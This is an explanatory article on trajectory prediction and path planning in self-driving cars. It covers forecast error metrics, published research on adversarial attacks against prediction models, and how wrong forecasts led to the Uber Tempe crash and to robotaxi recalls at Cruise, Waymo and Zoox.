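# Attacks and malfunctions in trajectory prediction and path planning for self-driving cars

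## How a self-driving car forecasts traffic and plans its path

Trajectory prediction software in a self-driving car estimates where nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. Path planning software then chooses the car's own course among them. Both work with trajectories, which are stored as positions at fixed time intervals. If the prediction is wrong, the car may plan a course through a space that another vehicle is about to occupy, or brake hard for a vehicle that would not have been in its way.

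An attacker can cause such errors by driving another car in a way that misleads the forecast, sending false sensor signals or radio messages, altering a map, or slipping bad examples into the software's training data. Software defects, hardware faults and unusual traffic can cause the same errors without an attack. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes itself as the first study of deliberate attacks on the forecast. The "ego vehicle" is engineers' term for the car whose decisions they are discussing.

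### One planning cycle

In a modular system, separate stages handle perception, prediction, planning and control. Autoware, an open-source driving system, is a convenient example because its documentation lists each stage's inputs and outputs. Suppose the ego vehicle is in the left lane of a road with two lanes in its direction, and a delivery van is a little way ahead in the right lane.

A self-driving car first detects the objects around it. According to Autoware's *Perception component design*, the detectors receive camera images, radar data and point clouds from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. They output a list of objects, each with a position and a class such as car, truck or pedestrian. The list covers a single instant, so it doesn't show whether a van detected now is the same one detected half a second ago.

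The tracker makes that connection by matching new detections to old ones. It gives each object an ID and estimates its velocity, so the van now has a motion history. Autoware also uses the tracks to keep an object on the list when the detector briefly misses it.

The prediction stage receives the tracked objects and a digital map of the lanes. It returns the paths each object might take, with a probability for each. For a van in the right lane, it might return a 95 per cent probability of staying in that lane and a 5 per cent probability of moving left.

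The planner receives these forecasts, the points of any obstacle the car must avoid, a grid marking blind spots from which something could emerge, the state of the traffic lights, and the ego vehicle's position and speed. Some of this information can arrive by radio. For example, Autoware can learn the state of a traffic light from V2X messages, which are sent by radio between vehicles or between vehicles and roadside equipment. The planner outputs one trajectory for the ego vehicle. According to Autoware's *Architecture 1.0*, the control stage turns that trajectory into commands that make the vehicle follow it.

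Then the sensors deliver new data and the sequence starts again, so the car drives only the first fraction of each plan before a new one replaces it. Zhang and colleagues describe prediction as a process that makes one forecast per time frame, at a fixed interval. In the three datasets they used, frames come two or five times a second. This repetition gives the car some protection, since the next cycle can correct a single bad forecast before it has much effect. It protects less against an error that persists over many cycles, so their attack also has a version that targets several consecutive forecasts.

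### The forecast and its error scores

*A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) treats prediction as a function from past states to future states. The input X holds the states of all observed road users over the last few time steps. A state usually includes a position and may include velocity, acceleration and heading. The model M returns Ŷ = M(X), the estimated states over the next few steps. Training adjusts M until Ŷ is close to Y, the road users' recorded states over those steps.

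In the usual setup for nuScenes, a collection of urban driving recordings, a model receives only two seconds of past motion and predicts the next six. For NGSIM, which covers highways, it receives three seconds and predicts the next five.

The simplest predictor assumes that every road user continues at constant velocity, which works tolerably well on an open motorway. Modern predictors are neural networks that also take in the lane map and the way road users influence one another, and many of them return several possible futures with a confidence for each. This matters a great deal at a junction, where a van may go straight on or turn right, and the average of those two paths would take it over the kerb. *Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) argues that in simple traffic a planner mostly needs one accurate predicted path, while at a busy junction it needs every manoeuvre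 a nearby road user might plausibly make.

Two scores dominate the literature. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between forecast and actual positions, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. With actual positions y₁ to yₙ and forecast positions ŷ₁ to ŷₙ, the definitions in *Diffusion^2* (2025), which presents a forecasting model, come to this:

ADE = (1/n) × (‖ŷ₁ − y₁‖ + ‖ŷ₂ − y₂‖ + … + ‖ŷₙ − yₙ‖)

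FDE = ‖ŷₙ − yₙ‖

The double bars stand for straight-line distance. Suppose the van keeps its lane at ten metres per second while the forecast shows it drifting left. Positions are in metres, with distance along the road first and distance to the left second.

| Time ahead | Actual position | Forecast position | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (10, 0) | (10, 0.5) | 0.5 m |
| 2 s | (20, 0) | (20, 1.5) | 1.5 m |
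| 3 s | (30, 0) | (30, 4.0) | 4.0 m |

The ADE is (0.5 + 1.5 + 4.0) / 3 = 2.0 metres and the FDE is 4.0 metres. Lanes in the datasets that Zhang and colleagues used are about 3.7 metres wide, so the last forecast point puts the van in the ego vehicle's lane. They assume that an average sideways error of more than half a lane (1.85 metres) will probably change what the ego vehicle does.

Scores are harder to compare when a model returns several forecasts. If the predictor in the example had also offered a second path, along the right lane, with an ADE of 0.2 metres, the model would score 0.2 on its better path but 1.1 on the average of the two. *Diffusion^2* reports the best of 20 forecasts, and *CAMNet* (2025), a model that forecasts vehicle movements from their radio messages, reports both a single forecast and the best of six. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026)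 averages over 20, because a car on the road can't know which forecast is best before the future happens. This is a good objection to best-of-several scoring, and a published ADE means little unless the reader knows which convention produced it. Da and colleagues found that, even then, a low ADE is only weakly related to good driving.

### Choosing a trajectory

A self-driving car plans at three levels. The route is the sequence of roads and lanes that leads to the destination. In Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, a separate routing module produces it. The manoeuvre is the next level down, such as keeping the lane, overtaking, giving way or stopping. The trajectory is the most detailed level and sets where the car will be at each moment. A car can follow the right route and choose a sensible manoeuvre but still hit something because its trajectory is half a metre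 off or a second late.

The standard way to think about the trajectory level is as a choice among candidates. The planner generates many possible trajectories, gives each a cost and takes the cheapest. A simple cost looks like this, with weights w that the engineers set:

cost = w₁ × collision risk + w₂ × rule violations + w₃ × lost progress + w₄ × discomfort

Test designers grade plans on much the same criteria. *The DAWN of World-Action Interactive Models* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests its planner on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores collision avoidance, staying on the drivable area, progress, comfort and time to collision, which is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their current speed and direction.

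An example with invented numbers shows how the forecast affects the plan. The ego vehicle can pass the van at its present speed or brake. The planner gives braking a penalty of 10 for lost time and discomfort. Passing has no penalty unless the van moves left and causes a crash, which has a penalty of 100. If the forecast gives the van a 5 per cent chance of moving left, the expected penalty for passing is 5, so the vehicle passes. If the forecast gives a 60 per cent chance, the expected penalty is 60, so the vehicle brakes. The decision changes at 10 per cent, so a small forecast error near that figure can change what the vehicle does, while a much larger error well above it has no effect.

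The example also simplifies by treating the van's behaviour as settled before the ego vehicle acts. Lu and colleagues object to forecasting before planning, because whether a gap stays open or another driver yields depends on what the ego vehicle does. Their planner proposes an action, forecasts how the scene would develop under it, revises the action, and repeats.

### Modular and end-to-end designs

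In a modular system, an engineer can inspect the forecast. When the car brakes unnecessarily, the engineer can tell from the records whether the detector reported an object that was not there, the tracker got a speed wrong or the planner's weights were poor. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) identifies two weaknesses of modular systems. Errors pass from one stage to the next, so one misclassified traffic light can lead to a collision. Information is also lost between stages, because a detector typically passes on only a box and a class label, and the planner never receives the rest of what the camera recorded.

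An end-to-end planner is a neural network that turns sensor data directly into a planned trajectory, or even into steering and pedal commands. As early as 1989, a three-layer network called ALVINN steered a vehicle using a camera and a laser range finder. Since then, the amount of training data has grown. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a common training recipe in which the network first imitates human drivers and then, largely in simulation, earns rewards for safe behaviour in rare situations. Because training adjusts the whole network at once, the early layers can learn to keep whatever information the driving task needs, but this also makes it hard to trace a bad decision to its cause.

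Some systems fall between the two designs. UniAD, a research system, puts perception, prediction and planning in a single network, but still produces a forecast within it that someone could inspect or corrupt. Other learned planners score a fixed set of candidate trajectories.

End-to-end learning now leads among researchers. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026), by Wang, Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, calls it a dominant paradigm. In consumer cars, the turning point was Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, in which one network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules. Nebot and Berrio Perez see end-to-end learning becoming a dominant commercial strategy, but their evidence relies heavily on Tesla, and most of the products they discuss have a human driver supervising.

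Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses a hybrid system. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model that the company trains end to end but that also produces explicit representations of objects and road elements as intermediate outputs. One component predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car, and a separate layer then checks each trajectory. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls that check non-negotiable and warns of "black box failures" in pure end-to-end systems. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, made the same argument against competitors in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, and Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar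 than people think* points out that the contrast with Tesla is easy to overstate, because Waymo doesn't rely on a large set of hand-written rules either.

Other developers are also combining classical and learned planners. At an industry summit in September 2026, Nvidia presented an architecture in which a classical stack and a learned one each propose a trajectory and an arbitration layer picks between them, according to 日経ビジネス電子版's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026). Autoware's second version adds learned planning beside its rule-based stack, which remains the default. Autoware's *Architecture design* includes a selector to check candidate trajectories and choose among them, but the selector does not yet run in release 2.0.0. Learned planners are replacing hand-written ones in new products, but several developers keep an independent check or an older stack alongside them.

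Planners can be tested in open loop or closed loop. An open-loop test feeds the software recorded data and scores its output, which has no effect on what happens next. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but doesn't react to the car. In a closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, the car's actions change the scene and other road users can react. Lu and colleagues report an open-loop result on nuScenes, where their plans lie on average 0.33 metres from the recorded path. Wang and colleagues tested their planner in closed loop on 220 routes in the driving simulator CARLA. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes a general move towards closed-loop tests. The distinction matters for attacks because an open-loop experiment can show that a forecast or plan changed, but not that the car would have crashed.

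### What an attacker wants, knows and can reach

Attackers may try to cause a crash, but some have lesser or different aims. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the attacker tries to make the car stop or leave its lane. A needless stop can be dangerous on a motorway, where the driver behind may not brake in time. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacker tries to hijack the car by driving ahead of it and showing its camera images that draw it off its route.

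Researchers describe how much an attacker knows about a system in terms borrowed from computer security. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attack as one in which the attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Many real cases would fall in between. *DTP-Attack* (2026) argues that real attackers often cannot see a model's internals. White-box access to a commercial car is more plausible when the manufacturer builds on an open-source model whose parameters anyone can download, as the CARLA experiments assume. Even when such access is unrealistic, white-box tests are useful for measuring how badly a system can fail against the best-informed attacker.

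Gaining access is often the harder part. Some attackers need only be on the road, for example by driving in the next lane or placing an object where the ego vehicle will pass. Others must get false data into a sensor, a radio channel or a map, or gain access to the training data months before the car leaves the factory. NIST treats control over training data and control over a finished model's inputs as separate capabilities, and an attacker may have one without the other.

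Many of the attacks use adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ only slightly from ordinary ones but produce very different outputs. A forecasting model's input is the van's motion history, so the attacker looks for small shifts in the van's positions that make the forecast error as large as possible without moving any position further than a set limit. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can search for these shifts with projected gradient descent. The attacker starts with a small random change and computes the gradient, which gives how fast the error would grow if each number in the input rose a little. The attacker then adjusts the change in the direction that increases the error fastest, shrinks it if it exceeds the limit, and repeats the process. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at one metre because a car 1.7 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has one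 metre to spare on each side. They also kept speed and acceleration within the range of the recorded driving so that a real vehicle could follow the altered path.

A black-box attacker lacks the parameters needed to compute the gradient directly, but can try many candidate changes, keep those that raise the error and vary them further. This takes more attempts but needs only the model's outputs. A car in traffic does not display its forecasts to bystanders, so even this attacker would probably need a copy of the software to experiment on. The remaining option is transfer, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, finds an adversarial example for it by white-box search, and uses that example against the real target. NIST notes that this often works, apparently because different models trained for the same task learn similar decision boundaries.

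## How a wrong forecast or plan leads to a crash

The car begins to follow a planned trajectory within a fraction of a second. The controller turns the plan into steering and braking commands. It smooths out sudden changes but doesn't check whether the path is sensible, so it will accurately follow a smooth path even if it leads into the back of a van.

Errors in earlier stages have more chances to be corrected. When a detector misplaces a van for one frame, the tracker combines the new position with earlier ones, which reduces the error. Little can stop a bad decision by the planner unless the car has a separate check on its trajectories, and that check can also fail if it relies on the same wrong forecast.

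A car can also act on a wrong forecast while all its sensors work. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash and tracked her until the impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and did not correctly predict her path. The car was travelling at 45 mph (20 m/s), so it had roughly 100 metres in which to stop after first detecting her. Firm braking at 6 m/s² would have needed about 34 metres, but the system recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before it happened. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported that the NTSB found the system was operating normally, with no faults or diagnostic messages. The wrong forecast was one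 of several failures, and the NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone.

### Four dangerous outcomes

A wrong forecast or plan can make a car brake too late, brake unnecessarily, swerve into danger or follow a wrong or forbidden route. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox have recalled software over errors that arose in ordinary traffic.

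Late braking is the easiest to work out. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and a van is standing in its lane 25 metres ahead. At speed v and braking rate a, the stopping distance is v² / 2a. With braking of 6 m/s² that comes to 225 / 12 = 18.75 metres, so the car stops 6.25 metres short of the van. Now suppose the forecast wrongly shows the van pulling away, and the planner brakes 0.8 seconds late. The car covers 12 metres in that time, which leaves 13 metres for braking:

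impact speed = √(v² − 2 × a × remaining distance) = √(225 − 156) ≈ 8.3 m/s

That is about 30 km/h. Other delays give these results:

| Delay | Distance left for braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | 25 m | stops 6.25 m short |
| 0.4 s | 19 m | stops 0.25 m short |
| 0.5 s | 17.5 m | hits the van at 3.9 m/s |
| 0.8 s | 13 m | hits the van at 8.3 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 10 m | hits the van at 10.2 m/s |

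IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes a feature called "action suppression", which delayed planned braking for one second while the system alerted the operator. Uber's engineers had added it to stop the car from making extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. Every developer faces a similar trade-off, because a planner that reacts to every doubtful forecast will often brake unnecessarily, but waiting for confirmation will sometimes make it brake too late.

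The same arithmetic applies to the car behind when the ego vehicle brakes unnecessarily. Suppose the ego vehicle is again travelling at 15 m/s, and another car follows 15 metres behind at the same speed. The forecast wrongly shows a van cutting in, which an attacker could provoke by driving as if about to change lanes, and the ego vehicle brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s². The driver behind takes 1.2 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard. The following car needs 36.75 metres to stop, 18 for the reaction and 18.75 for the braking. It has only 33.75 metres, the original gap plus the ego vehicle's stopping distance, so it hits the ego vehicle at 6 m/s. When both cars have the same speed and brakes, the gap must be at least speed times reaction time, here 18 metres. If the ego vehicle had braked at 3 m/s², the driver behind could have stopped in time.

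*AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) produced this kind of crash in simulation. It computed a plausible trajectory for one car that would mislead the forecast, and in one scene the ego vehicle stopped and the car behind ran into it. The simulation replayed the other cars' recorded movements, so the following car couldn't brake in response. A real driver might have avoided the collision.

Whether a car swerves depends heavily on its planner. Cao and colleagues attacked a planner that keeps to the middle of its lane and a more flexible one that can steer around obstacles. The flexible planner left the drivable area in 43 of 150 cases when it had to follow a single six-second plan to the end. The lane-keeping planner never left the drivable area, but it collided 26 times, compared with 10 for the flexible planner, partly because it couldn't swerve to avoid a head-on collision.

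A car on a wrong or forbidden route may still drive safely from moment to moment. It might take a turn correctly but end up where no permitted road leads to its destination, or enter a closed road whose hazard lies well beyond the few seconds that the planner considers. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests for such errors by putting faults into high-level commands instead of sensors or controllers. Monitors that check only the car's immediate safety may miss these faults.

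### Large harmless errors and small dangerous ones

If a forecast puts an oncoming car ten metres too far along the opposite carriageway, behind a crash barrier, its ADE is ten metres but the ego vehicle's plan stays the same. If the ego vehicle is about to overtake a cyclist with 0.4 metres to spare, a sideways error of half a metre is enough to cause a collision when the cyclist is nearer than forecast, though the same error does no harm when the cyclist is further away.

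Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation*, propose planning-aware metrics to take account of this. An obvious way to do so would be to run a planner on each forecast and compare the resulting plans, but then the score would depend on the planner. They instead learn a general planning cost from examples of driving, by finding the weights on progress, control effort and closeness to others that best explain what the drivers did. They then calculate how fast this cost changes as a road user's forecast position shifts. The size of that gradient is the planning sensitivity, s. Each road user's ordinary error counts for more when the sensitivity is high:

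planning-aware ADE = (1/n) × (k₁ × ADE₁ + k₂ × ADE₂ + … + kₙ × ADEₙ)

Several formulas for the weight k are possible. The worked example uses k = 1 + max(0, s − s\*), where s\* is the sensitivity for the path the road user actually took.

In the example, another vehicle approaches the ego vehicle head-on, with s\* = 0.57. Two forecasts of its path have the same ADE of 0.075 and the same FDE of 0.15. One veers into the ego vehicle's path and has a sensitivity of 0.90, so its weight is 1.33 and its planning-aware ADE rises to about 0.100. The other veers away and has a sensitivity of 0.21, so its planning-aware ADE stays at 0.075.

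This weighting gives no extra penalty to the forecast that veers away, even though the vehicle was approaching head-on and the forecast understates the danger. Such forecasts can make a car brake too late. In this form, the metric is better at detecting errors that cause needless avoidance than errors that hide a hazard.

The two researchers then tested the method on nuScenes in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021). The road users closest to the car usually had little effect on its plan, since many were pedestrians on the pavement. Distance is therefore a poor guide to whose forecast matters. One predictor, Trajectron++, was most accurate for the vehicles that influenced the plan most. Cao and colleagues later used planning-aware metrics to assess their attack. The attack raised ordinary forecast errors by more than 50 per cent but planning-aware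 errors by 37 per cent, which suggests that some of the added error made little difference to the plan.

### How well forecast accuracy predicts good driving

Standard error scores are a poor guide to how well a car will drive. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) connected eight predictors to two planners in a simulator of crowded traffic and scored the driving on safety, comfort and speed. They also measured each predictor's average displacement error (ADE) on fixed recordings from the same simulator. ADE had no significant correlation with driving performance for either planner. With the more sophisticated planner, the car tended to drive slightly better when the predictor was less accurate, though that result could be chance.

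The correlation became strong when Tran and colleagues measured ADE during the driving itself. A forecast influences what the ego vehicle does, which influences how other drivers respond, so the predictor must soon forecast traffic that no recording contained. They call this the dynamics gap and attribute 77.0 per cent of the mismatch to it with the simpler planner and 70.3 per cent with the other. By the same measure, allowing several forecasts per road user accounts for 70 per cent with the simpler planner, so the causes must overlap.

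The predictors' computing time also affected the driving scores. The table gives some of the scores with the more sophisticated planner, first in real time and then with the simulation running thirty times slower so that slow predictors had time to finish.

| Predictor | Time per forecast | Score in real time | Score in slowed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.761 |
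| LSTM, a small neural network | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.766 |
| HiVT, a larger network that uses the map | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.753 |
| Matching to similar past scenes | 0.248 s | 0.530 | 0.677 |

In real time, the car drove best with the crudest predictor, because it left the planner the most time to plan ahead. Faster computers would presumably reduce this advantage.

Other experiments had similar results. Da and colleagues based their finding of a weak link between ADE and driving performance on 9,059 real-world scenarios. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested predictors in 50 difficult scenes, such as merges and pedestrian crossings. They paired each predictor with a planner that uses only the likeliest forecast and with a contingency planner that prepares for several. With the contingency planner, the large predictor MTR crashed in 8 per cent of scenes, and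 a version with 86 per cent fewer parameters crashed in 2 per cent. The ranking is uncertain because those figures represent four crashes and one. The choice of planner made a clearer difference. Even with perfect knowledge of what other road users would do, the single-forecast planner crashed in 12 per cent of scenes and the contingency planner in 2 per cent.

A forecast's stated confidence can matter as well as the position it predicts. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) found that planners succeeded more often when the predictor's uncertainty matched its real error rate, though journeys were somewhat longer. Small improvements in calibration made no noticeable difference.

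End-to-end planners show a similar mismatch between error and driving performance. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) compared the plans of one such planner, VaVAM, with the paths human drivers took. The plans were closer to the human path in episodes that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 metres away) than in completed episodes (2.0 metres). Collisions were concentrated in the middle of the plans, which FDE ignores. Smoothing the middle of each plan changed its ADE by only about three centimetres on average, but raised the closed-loop driving score from 23.1 to 39.6.

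Broader scores predict closed-loop results better than narrow ones. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight planners' results on NAVSIM with their results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. The two rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order. NAVSIM's collision score alone had a correlation of only 0.45, partly because Bench2Drive also penalises cars that drive too slowly or run out of time. The sample was small, and some pairs of planners ranked in the opposite order on the two benchmarks.

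### When replanning can correct an error

Cao and colleagues tested replanning by having the ego vehicle make a new plan every half second instead of following one six-second plan. Collisions under attack fell from 26 to 12 out of 150 with the lane-keeping planner and from 10 to 7 with the flexible one. The flexible planner also left the road 23 times instead of 43. Replanning didn't remove the danger because the attack in these runs misled several forecasts in a row.

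Accidental faults are usually briefer. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) injected 5,000 random faults into driving systems from Nvidia and Baidu over several weeks. Some changed the commands to the steering, throttle or brakes, but the cars recovered every time without a safety violation. The systems recalculated so often that a wrong value rarely lasted long enough to matter. The researchers then used a statistical model to choose faults and moments likely to cause harm. Of the 561 faults it selected, 460 created a hazard, all in 68 of 7,200 scenes.

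Those scenes differed from the others in how little room the car had. Jha and colleagues measure this margin as the free distance ahead minus the stopping distance, a comparison that formal safe-distance rules refine. Dividing the margin by the car's speed gives the time available to correct a mistake. In the example of the stationary van, that time is 6.25 / 15, or about 0.42 seconds. A planner that updates ten times a second can therefore recover from four wrong forecasts in a row, while one that updates twice a second can't recover from any. In one of Jha and colleagues' motorway scenes, another driver's lane change cut the margin to 2 metres at 33.5 m/s. That left about 0.06 seconds, less than two cycles of a system running 30 times a second, and a single corrupted throttle command caused a crash.

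Frequent replanning can also cause trouble when the forecasts keep changing. Bouzidi and colleagues found that the single-forecast planner drove jerkily when the predictor's likeliest forecast kept switching between manoeuvres. The contingency planner was less sensitive to these switches. Its alternative plans all begin with the same movements, so the car can wait for a clearer forecast before committing to one of them. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between steady forecasts and good driving, but their planners controlled only the car's speed, so this may not conflict with Bouzidi and colleagues' finding.

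## Failures without an attacker

The software in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 kept changing its forecast of her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her motion history, so it made the next forecast with almost no record of how she had been moving. Crashes and recalls at Cruise, Waymo and Zoox have since shown other ways working software can misjudge ordinary traffic.

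### How the Uber car lost a pedestrian's motion history

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a likely goal. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to objects classified as "other" and treated them as stationary. When an object's classification changed, the software ignored all positions recorded before the change.

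The pedestrian was pushing her bicycle across the road from the car's left to its right. This is the sequence in the car's records:

| Time before impact | Class | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | No path, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 s | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the left lane |
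| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 s | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its way |

Losing her history explains why the software so often forecast that she would stand still. Whenever it kept her in one class long enough to build up a new history, it assumed a goal that took her along the road instead of across it. The software could forecast someone crossing away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. Keeping her history might therefore not have been enough without also changing the assumed goals.

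The wrong forecast led directly to a wrong plan. At 1.5 seconds, the planner treated her as stationary and chose to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds that manoeuvre was no longer possible.

Uber had also capped automatic braking at 7 m/s². If braking that hard couldn't prevent a collision, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. Uber's system also switched off the emergency braking built by Volvo, the car's maker, during automated driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's walk. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification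 changes, and to brake as hard as its limit allows even when a collision is unavoidable. It also made Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving.

### Three crashes that companies attributed to prediction

US manufacturers report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees recalls. For a robotaxi fleet, a recall usually means a software update, and Cruise, Waymo and Zoox had each installed the update before filing the reports described here. The companies write these reports, so the stated causes are their own findings.

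On 23 March 2023 a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible connection. The bus had pulled out from a stop in front of the car. The car detected both sections at first, but as the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed down. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car braked too late because its software wrongly determined that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it.

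The car could detect the rear section of the bus throughout. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* explains that the software had recognised that the bus was articulated, and so predicted that the connected rear section would follow the front one. A simpler predictor that treated the rear section as an ordinary vehicle would probably have detected that it was slowing.

The car hit the bus at about 10 mph, which slightly damaged the car's front fender and injured no one. Cruise traced the error to a software release of 12 January and updated all 300 affected vehicles on 25 March. The company called the problem exceptionally rare, partly because its cars had driven over a million driverless miles with no other collision of this kind. But the faulty release had been in use for only ten weeks, so only some of those miles were driven with it.

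Waymo's case involved a pickup truck that was being towed backwards and at an angle in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. The tow truck was improperly driving straight along a shared turn lane in the middle of the road, and the pickup stuck out into the travel lane on the right. A Waymo car approached from behind in that lane and struck the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck carried on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

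Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the defect to an incorrect prediction of the towed vehicle's motion. The error could arise when the towed vehicle's rearmost wheels were turned, so that it stayed at an angle instead of following directly behind the tow truck. Waymo does not specify which path the software predicted. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and caused no injuries. The company updated all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024.

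Two Waymo cars made the same mistake within minutes of each other when they met an arrangement of vehicles that the company considered exceptionally rare. Cars that run the same software are prone to the same errors, so a rare object that stays on the road can cause several crashes before engineers can respond.

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, reported that its software, like Cruise's, wrongly predicted that a car would keep moving. On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas was approaching a passenger car that was edging towards its lane. According to a company statement quoted in Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash*, the robotaxi's software predicted that the car would continue, and the robotaxi slowed down and steered right. The car stopped in the shoulder lane, and the robotaxi braked hard but still hit it. Zoox reported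 minor damage to both vehicles and no injuries, according to Quartz.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the defect to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that could occur above 40 mph when a vehicle crept out of a driveway and then halted. The confidence matters as much as the mistake, because it is hard to tell whether a driver edging out of a driveway will stop or go. A forecast that gave both outcomes a substantial probability could have let the planner slow down without committing to a swerve. The swerve may even have caused the collision, since it apparently took the robotaxi towards the side where the other car stopped.

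Zoox's descriptions of the other car don't quite match. The company said publicly that the car was "quickly approaching" the robotaxi's lane, but its recall report describes vehicles that encroach gradually. NHTSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2025) also describes a slow approach. A confident forecast that the car would pull out is easier to excuse if the car was moving fast.

The company paused all its driverless vehicles after the crash. It resumed service two days later in areas with lower maximum speeds, after simulations showed that the error occurred only above 40 mph. It released the corrected software to the affected vehicles on 16 and 17 April. The recall covered 270 vehicles.

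### School buses, floods and closed lanes

A wrong forecast can also make a car break a traffic rule without hitting anything. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an interaction between prediction and planning. The cars had a rule against obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a stopped bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on to clear the path.

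Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to this behaviour and no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November 2025 it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over making way for another vehicle. This is a sensible fix because the planner should still wait even if the car wrongly predicts that the bus is about to leave.

The violations continued. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. The NTSB is investigating further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether an earlier remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports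 that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished the update. NHTSA has yet to determine why. The remedy may have been incomplete, or the later incidents may have had a different cause, such as a failure to recognise the bus's signals.

Waymo attributed another failure to the car's response to a hazard it had detected. On 20 April 2026, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Better detection alone would not have helped, because the car needed to stop. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo changed its maps and restricted where its cars could drive in bad weather.

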